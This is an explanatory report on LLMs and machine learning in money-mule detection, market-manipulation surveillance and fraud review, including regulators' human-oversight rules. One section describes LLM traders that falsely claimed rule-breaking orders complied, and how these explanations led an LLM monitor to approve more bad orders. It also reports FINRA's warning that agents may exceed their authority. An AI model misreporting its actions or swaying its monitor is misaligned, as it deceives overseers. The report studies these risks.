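One of the two sample narratives in the paper may misinterpret the customer's age. It describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for crime. The detector's most important feature is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the LLM may have presented the customer's age as a long account history. The analyst confirmed the alert, but that does not make the narrative correct. The narrative also repeatedly describes facts as suspicious when "combined", although the LLM had received only each feature's separate contribution and no measure of how the features interacted.

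People misread attributions too. Zhang and colleagues write that low transaction activity lowers SHAP values and conclude that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule. By their own definition, a negative value lowers the risk score, so they should have concluded the opposite.

### One month with three analysts

OCBC used the system for one month with three full-time analysts. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which the team could investigate about 100. The table compares the results with those of the bank's previous system, a set of five rule-based reports. Yield is the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules. The last two rows are approximate counts calculated from the published figures.

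| | Rule-based reports | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | 129 | 269 |
| Alerts not confirmed | 82 | 33 |

The team handled 91 more alerts and confirmed about 140 more mules, so the extra alerts were not just false alarms. The higher yield is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the alerts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 28-point difference is roughly 20 to 36 points.

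The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would make 400 cases instead of 302. They also claim "60% incremental adverse detection" beyond existing reviews, while the counts above imply a 109% increase. The 60% may refer to mules that no other review had found, but the paper does not define the figure.

A bigger weakness is that the analysts who confirmed the alerts could see the model's score and narrative. If these made them more willing to call a customer a mule, the yield would rise without the bank catching more criminals. The confirmed cases also go back into the training data, so the model could learn from customers wrongly labelled as mules. The bank could check whether the score and narrative influence analysts by having other investigators judge a sample of the same customers without seeing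 either.

Yield also does not measure recall, so the new system may have missed some mules that the old rules would have caught. A month is too short to see whether criminals adapt to the system. The results come from a single bank, whose customers and mule cases may differ from those elsewhere.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the narratives from that of the detector, because both were new. Analysts found the charts of SHAP values in an earlier version slow to interpret. They said the narratives helped them see quickly whether an alert was plausible and pointed them to suspicious accounts that had not yet moved much money, so they could monitor those accounts for a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the time saved or compare decisions made with and without the narratives. Experiments discussed later test whether explanations improve fraud analysts' decisions.

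### The argument over interpretable models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher yield to LightGBM's ability to learn combinations of features, whereas the old rules tested each feature in isolation. This is plausible, but the systems also differed in that people had set the rules' thresholds by hand, while LightGBM learned from labelled cases and ranked customers so that analysts could start with the riskiest. An interpretable model can also learn from labelled cases and rank customers, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one on the same features, so the 28-point gain does not measure what the bank would lose by using one.

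Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such a bank might lose nothing. She calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when data consist of meaningful, structured features. Her team found this when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did.

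Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in principle. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may use different features. COMPAS, for example, is a secret model that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

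This objection applies less to Shapley values, because they come from the model itself and add up exactly to its score. But they are still a summary, as the two models with identical attributions showed, and an LLM's narrative summarizes them in turn, less precisely.

The case for a complex detector is strongest when mules can be identified only by a combination of features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* notes that generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature, lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complex interactions between many features. An additive model may therefore miss a mule who stands out only through a particular mix of age, new accounts, payment speed and contacts.

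An interpretable model may also be too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) show a loan-default model that is a single equation with 42 features. Every part is visible, but few reviewers could follow it. They shortened it to a rule with seven features, such as a high amount of interest received and a low last payment. Across four financial datasets, removing features barely reduced accuracy. Simplifying further could reduce the rule's agreement with the original model faster than it reduced accuracy. A short rule can therefore be good enough to replace the long model but still explain it poorly.

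### Measured gaps in accuracy

Recent comparisons on financial data give some idea of how much predictive performance is lost by using interpretable models. Schwartz and colleagues predicted loan defaults at Lending Club, an American lending platform. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used data on credit defaults in Taiwan and a survey of bank account ownership in four East African countries. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, studied card fraud in Europe.

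The complex model in each case was XGBoost, another form of gradient boosting. Logistic regression, the usual interpretable model in credit scoring, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is more flexible because it learns a curve for each feature and can add effects for pairs of features. Reviewers can inspect every curve.

| Data | Measure | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
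|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (Schwartz and colleagues) | ROC AUC | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Taiwan (Kanziga and colleagues) | ROC AUC | 0.719 | – | 0.775 |
| East Africa (Kanziga and colleagues) | ROC AUC | 0.854 | – | 0.873 |
| Card fraud (Fazel and colleagues) | F1 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.839 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a default, above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.003 to 0.056 lower than XGBoost. The EBM did slightly better than XGBoost in both tests that included it. On the Lending Club data, the EBM with only ten features performed about as well as XGBoost with all of them.

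The card-fraud result is weaker than it looks. The data contain only 492 frauds, and the published rates suggest that the EBM caught about 83 of the 110 or so in the test set, while XGBoost caught about 81. In addition, 28 of the 30 features are abstract combinations with names such as "V17", which the data's publishers created to protect privacy, so a reviewer can inspect the EBM's curve for V17 but cannot learn what the customer did.

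Kanziga and colleagues also tested a compromise that adds an XGBoost correction to a logistic regression. It scored within 0.004 of XGBoost on both datasets and showed how much of each prediction came from the readable regression. In the East African data, some groups were more likely to receive predictions that relied heavily on the opaque correction, which an average gap in accuracy does not show. Rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to receive such a prediction, and people with at most primary schooling were 32 points more likely than those with more education.

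Larger studies outside finance also find that good interpretable models can compete. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models with one another and found that none was consistently best across 79 classification datasets. A firm that tries only one may therefore wrongly conclude that interpretability reduces performance.

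Some studies report large gaps between interpretable and complex models. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods (2025)* reports an AUC of 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.998 for a combination of three boosting models. The published rates imply that roughly half of the test cases were fraudulent, so the result may not apply to real payments. A single decision tree reached 0.925 on the same data, which suggests that much of the gap came from choosing a weak interpretable model.

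None of these comparisons involved money mules. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks all cases, but OCBC's analysts see only about the top 0.4%, and two models with similar AUCs could perform quite differently there. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models (2020)* recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much added complexity improves performance. OCBC could train an EBM on its 280 features, mix the EBM's top 100 cases each week with LightGBM's, and have analysts review them without knowing which model flagged each one. If the EBM found nearly as many mules, the bank could show analysts the model's actual calculation instead of an approximation.

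### Language models as detectors

An LLM could also detect suspicious transactions itself and give its reasons in the same answer. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on synthetic data from IBM. For each transaction, software extracted the surrounding network of accounts and payments and wrote it out as text. The prompt contained eight examples of laundering patterns and four of innocent activity. GPT-4o had to decide whether the new transaction was suspicious, explain why and name the pattern.

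GPT-4o correctly classified 63.7% of a set of 1,000 laundering transactions and 1,000 lawful ones, while guessing would have been right half the time. Its recall was 67.7% and its precision 62.7%, so it flagged about 403 of the lawful transactions. In the earlier example of a million payments with 100 illicit ones, the same error rates would produce about 403,000 false alerts and 68 true ones, or about one true alert in every 6,000.

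GPT-4o recognised simple patterns best. It found 80% of "fan-out" cases, in which one account pays many others, but only 54% of cases with a random structure. Pirmorad did not run a conventional detector on the same cases, and newer LLMs may do better. The result may also depend on the information given to the LLM, since retrieved evidence made a large difference in Torres and colleagues' tests.

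Pirmorad describes the LLM's readable explanations as a major advantage over conventional detectors, but a sample answer in the paper shows that a readable explanation can still be wrong. GPT-4o labelled a transaction "fan-out" and fluently described large, frequent transfers by cheque, card and bank payment. However, the transfers it described all went from one account to a single other account, which is not fan-out. A reviewer who knew the definition could spot the contradiction without looking at the data. The study did not measure how often the explanations contained this kind of error.

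Running an LLM on every transaction would be expensive, so Pirmorad suggests having a cheaper model sort the cases first and send only borderline ones to the LLM. Those are likely to be the hardest cases, so the LLM's accuracy on them could be lower than 63.7%. A bank would need to test the LLM on borderline cases alone before letting it decide any of them.

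## Market manipulation: language models reading trades

Market surveillance looks for people who trade to mislead others about supply, demand or price. A manipulative order can look the same as an honest one, and the difference often lies in the trader's intent. By contrast, when police trace stolen money to a mule's account, the payments themselves are strong evidence.

In spoofing, a trader places orders that she means to cancel before anyone trades with her. A large buy order suggests demand, other traders raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them at the higher price. In wash trading, the same person is both buyer and seller, so other traders see activity although the owner hasn't changed. Marking the close means trading heavily just before the market closes to move the closing price, which often determines what funds and derivatives are worth.

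Spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them), wash trading (trading with oneself) and marking the close (trading to move the closing price) all resemble ordinary trading. Market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, cancel most of their orders as prices move. Two desks at one bank can trade with each other by accident, and index funds trade near the close because they have to match the closing price.

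### One order sequence with two explanations

In an invented example, other traders are bidding $20.00 for a share when Trader A sends these orders:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | A offers to sell 500 shares at $20.05 |
| 10:14:04 | A bids for 10,000 shares at $19.99 |
| 10:14:06 | Another trader buys A's 500 shares at $20.05 |
| 10:14:07 | A cancels the bid for 10,000 shares |

A may be spoofing. Its bid was large enough to suggest strong demand, but it was a cent below the best bid, so A was unlikely to buy the shares. A sold 500 shares for $25 more than it would have received at the best bid, which is worthwhile only if A does it many times.

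Or A may be a dealer who needed 10,000 shares to hedge an options trade with a client. The client withdrew at 10:14:07, so A cancelled the bid. The 500 shares belonged to a different client.

A human analyst would look up:

- how often A cancels a large order just after a small trade on the other side, and how often A cancels large orders otherwise
- how close the bid came to trading, using a replay of the order book
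- whether A's software cancelled the bid automatically, and under what instruction
- what happened at 10:14:07 in the news and in the prices of related shares, options and futures
- whether A or a linked account held other positions that gained from a higher price
- A's messages and recorded calls, including any about the options trade.

Communications surveillance is the monitoring of what traders write and say. A message such as "pull the bid once we've sold" would be better evidence of intent than anything in the order record. LLMs suit this work because the evidence is text, and panellists at the A-Team webinar described giving analysts AI-selected extracts from messages. But the quoted message could also be an honest instruction to cancel an order the desk no longer needed, so an analyst would still have to read it alongside the trades.

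Neela (2026) notes in *AIMM-X* that researchers usually cannot tell which past trading episodes were manipulation unless a regulator brought a case, often years later. Days missing from a regulator's list of manipulated days may also have been manipulated. Many researchers therefore test detectors on trades they invented themselves.

### ReguSim: invented trades with known answers

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as market monitors. The paper's simulated market, also called ReguSim, has LLMs trade while software blocks any order that breaks a rule. For the surveillance test, the paper introduces a separate benchmark, ReguBench, which uses trades that a program writes from templates and includes none of the LLM traders' orders.

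The program produced 225 scenarios of 60, 200 or 500 records, with different amounts of noise. The scenarios covered wash trading, spoofing, marking the close, pump-and-dump (driving up a price and then selling) and churning (repeated trading with little net change). Luo and colleagues took two manipulative and two innocent records from each scenario, 900 in total. The template determines the correct answer for each record. For instance, a spoofing record is one in which the manipulator cancels an order of 500 to 1,999 shares.

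The monitor receives one marked record and up to four records on either side of it. The records show times, account names, prices, quantities, whether each order was a purchase or a sale, and whether the trader cancelled it. The prompt describes each kind of manipulation in a sentence. The model must classify the marked record as manipulative or not and give its reasons and evidence. It has only a few seconds' or minutes' worth of orders and nothing else from the analyst's list above.

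In one case, all four models correctly flagged a cancelled order to sell 1,856 shares. The same account had cancelled seven large orders within the nine records, and its two completed trades were for only 49 and 52 shares. In another case, the marked record was an innocent account's purchase of 29 shares, surrounded by another account's repeated trades of 300 shares. Astra and Claude Fable cleared the purchase, but Kimi and DeepSeek called it wash trading, apparently blaming the innocent account for the other account's behaviour.

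Luo and colleagues compared the models to hand-written rules and a logistic regression, both of which used only the same nine records. The last row of the table is a calculation for a monitor that flags everything. F1 is averaged over 45 groups of cases, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall shown.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
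| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Flag every record | 50.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% |

Astra and DeepSeek scored lower than a monitor that flags everything, which is possible because half of the records were manipulative and F1 doesn't count innocent records that are correctly cleared. Kimi and Claude Fable had almost the same F1, but Kimi's figures imply that it flagged roughly 60% of the innocent records, compared with about 25% for Claude Fable and 18% for the rules.

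Even an 18% false-positive rate would be far too high in a real market. If one record in 1,000 were manipulative, the rules would raise about 250 false alerts for every true one, and Claude Fable would raise about 330. An LLM with these error rates could not scan a whole market, though it might still help with alerts from another system.

The logistic regression's large lead is partly an artefact of the test. It was trained on 900 labelled records from the same templates as the test records, and few firms have 900 confirmed cases of manipulation. It scored 100% on spoofing and on marking the close, which suggests that the templates left simple clues, such as a fixed order size. The rules are a fairer comparison because they were not trained on labelled examples, although the same researchers set the rules' thresholds and designed the templates.

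The monitors also lacked information that determined some of the correct answers. In the templates for marking the close, the manipulative records are the last three in an artificial trading period, but the monitor is not shown where the period ends. In the pump-and-dump templates, they come from the middle fifth of the scenario, but the monitor is not shown a record's position. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret the evidence sensibly and still be marked wrong.

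The records don't show traders' intentions either, and they include no information like the client's withdrawal from Trader A's options deal. A high score would show that a model recognises large cancelled orders, but not that it can tell spoofing from lawful cancellation.

### Account names that gave away the answer

The accounts in ReguBench originally had names that hinted at their roles in the scenario. Luo and colleagues replaced these with random neutral names and left everything else unchanged, including which trades came from the same account. All four models did worse:

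| Monitor | F1 with revealing names | F1 with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% |

Without this control, the study would have supported the opposite conclusion. Three of the four models beat the rules by more than ten points when the names were revealing, but none did clearly better than the rules when the names were neutral, and Astra and DeepSeek did worse.

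A firm that tests an LLM on its own past cases could make the same mistake. If the files include the name of a trader whom the firm later dismissed, or a case number used only for confirmed abuse, the model may get the answer from that detail rather than from the trades. Replacing the names before the test takes little work. The firm should find out how well the model does without the trader's identity, even if an analyst may have good reason to consider it.

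The models' verdicts also depended on how Luo and colleagues presented the task. Rewording the prompt and reordering its sections lowered Claude Fable's F1 by 8.1 points in one version and raised it by 1.9 in another. Adding 17 figures calculated from the same records, such as the share of orders cancelled, did not clearly help any model and lowered Claude Fable's F1 by 3.5 points. A firm should therefore repeat its accuracy test whenever it edits the prompt, even if the meaning stays the same.

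### When the trader explains the order

Luo and colleagues also used ReguSim to test whether a trader's explanation helps or misleads an LLM monitor. The traders were copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one session, the rules forbade trading more than 10% away from the previous day's closing price. One trader correctly wrote that the price had risen by 15.4%, beyond the limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule, but the market software rejected it.

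The researchers gave 256 such orders to the four monitors from the surveillance test. The software had rejected half of them. Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the trader's holdings. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to check the order and each factual claim against the records reduced this to 2. It rejected no good orders in any of these conditions.

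Of the 19 mistakes, 18 involved orders for which the trader had too little cash or too few shares, a condition that a few lines of code can check exactly. Neither the explanation nor the instruction had a clear effect on the other three monitors, and all the explanations came from one trading model. Still, the result is a reason for a reviewer, human or machine, to reach a first judgement before reading the explanation given by the person or system under review.

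### A detector tested on a regulator's dates

Researchers can use regulators' cases to test detectors on real trades. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) used an interim order that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued in July 2025. SEBI alleged that the trading firm Jane Street had manipulated BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares, on 18 days. Jane Street disputes this. SEBI alleged that on 15 of the days the firm pushed the index up and then let it fall back to benefit its options positions, and that on the other three it used a form of marking the close.

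The detector is an autoencoder, not an LLM. An autoencoder learns to compress data and rebuild it. This one was trained on data from 2022, when SEBI identified no manipulation, so it rebuilds ordinary trading well and unusual trading badly. A large error triggers an alert. The detector uses only three features of each option: its price, the volatility implied by that price, and the speed at which the option's delta changes. Delta is how much an option's price moves when the index moves by one point.

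Chen and Hybinette set the alert threshold using 2023 data and tested the detector on 209 trading days in 2024. SEBI had identified manipulation on ten of them. The detector flagged 41 days, including all ten. A random selection of 41 days would have included about two. Precision was 24.4%, which is probably a lower limit. SEBI had examined only the 30 most profitable days minute by minute, so some of the other 31 flagged days may also have involved manipulation.

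With three features, there are only eight combinations to try, so Chen and Hybinette could calculate exact Shapley values for each sampled reading from every alert. The values did little to help sort true alerts from false ones, because the mix of features behind the unconfirmed alerts was almost identical to the mix on SEBI's days, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Chen and Hybinette consider this consistent with unrecorded manipulation, but acknowledge that extreme days in general could look the same. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, around the announcement of India's general election results, an explanation that an analyst would find in the news rather than in the Shapley values.

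It is unclear whether using only three features reduced accuracy, because nobody tested a model with many more features on the Indian data. More complex models with the same three features did no better. One that also learned from sequences caught nine days with 47 alerts.

The lack of data on who traded is a clearer limitation. On 10 July 2024, one of the days on which the close was allegedly marked, the index barely moved in the final hour, and several of the models that Chen and Hybinette compared raised no alert. SEBI could see from its own records that one participant accounted for more than 35% of trading in the relevant futures during that hour. Public prices do not include this information, so no explanation based on them could reveal it.

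Chen and Hybinette also tried a simple formula on two thinly traded American shares, using dates from a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The formula gives a high score when a price rises over ten minutes and falls back within five, with more weight if trading is heavy. It ranked the days of alleged manipulation well, with ROC AUCs of 0.91 and 0.81. The speed of the price change alone did little better than guessing. A reviewer can check this formula by looking at a price chart, without a post-hoc explanation.

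### A transparent score that nobody has validated

Neela designed AIMM-X for researchers and smaller firms that cannot obtain an exchange's order data. The system compares each share's daily return, volatility and public attention with the previous 20 trading days and flags periods when they are unusually high together. It then ranks the flagged periods by adding up six factors, such as the size of the price moves and the rise in attention. This calculation also serves as the explanation, because a reviewer can see exactly how much each factor contributed.

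Neela ran AIMM-X on 24 American shares and funds in 2024 and found 233 suspicious periods. There is no measure of how many involved manipulation, and Neela presents them only as candidates for a person to investigate. The attention data were simulated rather than collected from Reddit, news sites and other sources.

The ranking has a more basic fault, which is that Neela did not put the factors on a common scale. The top period, for Meta's shares, scored about 7.2 million, and all but about ten points came from the size of the price moves. The 15 highest-ranked periods also all began on 10 January, the third trading day in the data, when there was so little price history for comparison that even an ordinary move looked enormous. Neela recognises this problem, but also suggests that the dates reflect market stress around inflation news.

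Transparency made the fault easy to find, since anyone could see which factor was responsible, but it did not make the ranking correct. AIMM-X also cannot detect spoofing or wash trading directly, because daily prices do not show cancelled orders or who was on each side of a trade. This limitation comes from the public data, not the interpretable score. An exchange could apply an equally transparent formula to its own order book, including account identities and cancellations.

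### The European duty of human analysis

European Union law already requires people to take part in market surveillance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets detailed rules under the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 3(4) requires trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades to ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" when monitoring for and identifying abuse. Article 3(5) extends this requirement to the steps venues take to prevent abuse. According to the preamble, trained staff should do the analysis.

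The regulation does not require a person to read every alert, but its preamble calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. A firm that let an LLM clear alerts and checked only a sample would therefore have to argue that this was appropriate. Under Article 3(2), the firm must also be able to explain its level of automation to the supervisor. This duty concerns the firm's surveillance process, unlike the EU rules on automated decisions about customers, discussed later, which protect the person affected.

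Firms may pay an outside provider to analyse data and generate alerts, but they remain fully responsible. Article 3(7) requires them to keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work and to have direct access to the relevant information about how it is done. A firm that could not find out how a purchased LLM service produced its alerts would have difficulty meeting these conditions.

Article 3(8) requires firms to keep their analysis of possible abuse for five years, including the reasons for reporting or not reporting it. This is stricter than the American rule on cleared money-laundering alerts. An LLM could write the reasons at little cost, but if they were unfaithful, the record would misstate why the firm cleared an alert.

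The United Kingdom kept these provisions after leaving the EU, and its version appears in the FCA's *Article 3 Prevention, monitoring and detection* (2016).

### The FCA and FINRA on human oversight

Dominic Holland, the FCA's director of market oversight, went further in a November 2025 speech, *Composing the future*, calling a human in the loop "essential to ensure AI is safe and responsible" because a machine may not recognise behaviour that an analyst would know is deceptive (Holland, 2025). He added that a machine will try to maximise profit, though this is a better argument for supervising an AI trader than an AI monitor. Trader A's cancelled bid illustrates the first concern, because judging it depends more on the analyst's knowledge of clients and hedges than on the orders themselves.

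In the speech, Holland welcomed the use of LLMs in surveillance, provided that firms test and govern them well. He did not say how many decisions a person should review, and the speech is not a rule. By his figures, the FCA receives 400 million order-book messages a day, so people can look only at what software has selected. He also mentioned a 2024 event at which firms tested AI models for detecting market abuse, but gave no results.

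In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers. According to McGuireWoods (2025), its Rule 3110 requires them to have a reasonably designed system for supervising their business, including outsourced work. This duty is more general than the EU's requirement of human analysis.

In December 2025, FINRA published an oversight report with a separate section on generative AI. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that the section reminds firms of their existing obligations and discusses AI agents for the first time. According to Goodwin (2026), FINRA neither favors nor opposes particular technologies but stresses continued human involvement. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) reports that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they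 use.

FINRA advises testing models for accuracy and bias and logging prompts and outputs. It also warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or be hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. ReguSim's results support logging prompts, since a seemingly harmless change in wording altered a monitor's accuracy by eight points.

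LLMs also add to the communications that firms have to supervise. Plyler (2025) points out that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence or as communications with retail or institutional customers, each with its own requirements for review and storage. A broker that uses an LLM to read its traders' messages may therefore also need to review the messages its chatbots send to customers.

McGuireWoods reports that FINRA wants firms to look for manipulation schemes that span several products or customers, particularly in shares of small companies and where people work together to promote shares on social media. Neither ReguBench nor AIMM-X tests this well, because ReguBench's monitors were given at most nine records in one share and AIMM-X had only simulated social media data. To catch such a scheme, a firm would have to link accounts and products before asking an LLM or an analyst to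 judge the trades.

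## Fraud analysts: whether human review improves decisions

OCBC's trial did not establish whether explanations help analysts decide. Feedzai, the fraud-software firm behind the FiFAR dataset, took part in two experiments that compared the decisions professional fraud analysts made about real purchases with and without explanations. The explanations were lists of features, not text written by an LLM.

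### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Both experiments used the fraud system of a large online retailer. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, whose scores are the least conclusive.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three analysts 1,300 such purchases in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the payment details and the customer's history. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added the six features that had moved the score most. Three post-hoc methods chose these features: SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the complex one's outputs near the case) and TreeInterpreter (which tracks how the score changes along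 each tree's branches). The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the purchases were fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
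| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score saved the analysts 15 seconds per purchase but cut their accuracy by 11 points, to about chance level. With explanations, they recovered part of the loss, but that gain was not statistically significant. The 11-point drop is also uncertain because its p-value was 0.08. Jesus and colleagues counted it as significant because they had set the threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

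Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, with the same analysts but new purchases. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the real rate among purchases the retailer's analysts review. Each condition had 500 purchases, and analysts could escalate a doubtful one to a senior colleague, as they do at work. In two new conditions, analysts saw fake explanations made of either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

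The main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is

(3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate purchases).

The 4 stands for the purchase itself plus future business worth three times as much. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the future business. An approved fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a blocked legitimate purchase of the same value.

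Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly but takes ten minutes. The table's last column excludes those ten minutes to show roughly how long the analysts themselves spent.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | Dollar regret | Escalated | Seconds per purchase | Seconds without escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
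| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

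In this experiment, the score raised accuracy because analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases. They caught no more fraud, so dollar regret hardly changed. They were also faster, but about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating less often.

Explanations produced no significant improvement and slowed the analysts down. Real explanations did about as well as fake ones. Yet analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with a real explanation, compared with 24% with only the score. They caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a real explanation. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, including a harmful one.

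An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But the analysts did better on dollar regret, which would have been about 13% if every purchase had been approved, assuming that fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions mainly to the fraud rate and the choice of measure. The fraud rate does explain part of the difference. Applying the recall and false-positive rates from the 2021 experiment to a queue with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 77% with data alone and between 78% and 81% with explanations. The explanations then look slightly better, although the analysts' behaviour is the same.

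The same calculation gives only 72% for the score without explanations, so the fraud rate alone cannot explain why the score lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who were used to less fraud judged badly when half the purchases were fraudulent. Chance could also explain the reversal, since the 2021 experiment had only 200 purchases in each relevant condition. Practice may also have had an effect, because the same three people had already worked with scores and explanations by the second experiment, and they went through the stages in a fixed order both times.

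Neither experiment gives good evidence that explanations help. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations, compared with the score alone, was not statistically significant. In their follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study did find a significant gain from explanations, which makes the two experiments seem to disagree more than they do.

Both studies also lacked a condition in which the model decided alone. They test what a score adds to an analyst's judgement, but a bank that already uses an LLM to judge alerts needs to know what an analyst adds to the model's decisions.

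### When overrides lower accuracy

In an invented example, a model is correct on 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 errors but overturns 45 of its correct answers. That leaves 900 + 30 − 45 = 885 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

Her record sounds respectable, since she corrected 30% of the errors and spoiled only 5% of the right answers. Accuracy falls anyway because there were nine times as many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *e* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *o* the share of its right answers that she overturns, review raises accuracy only when

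(1 − *a*) × *e* > *a* × *o*.

If every change the analyst makes either corrects an error or introduces one, more than half of her changes have to be right for her review to improve accuracy. In the example, 30 of 75 were right, or 40%.

The same reviewer would improve a weaker model. If the model were right on 800 of 1,000 cases, she would correct 60 errors and change 40 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%. At these rates, her review raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about 86% of the time. If a bank upgrades its model without changing how people review it, review that used to raise accuracy could therefore start to lower it.

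This conclusion can reverse if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the 30 errors the reviewer corrected were listed people whom the model had cleared, and the 45 correct answers she changed were innocent customers whom she escalated. Leaving aside her time, the review is worthwhile if a miss does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless escalation, as it almost certainly does in sanctions screening. If instead she cleared 45 listed people and spared 30 innocent customers from escalation, the fall in accuracy greatly understates the harm the review did.

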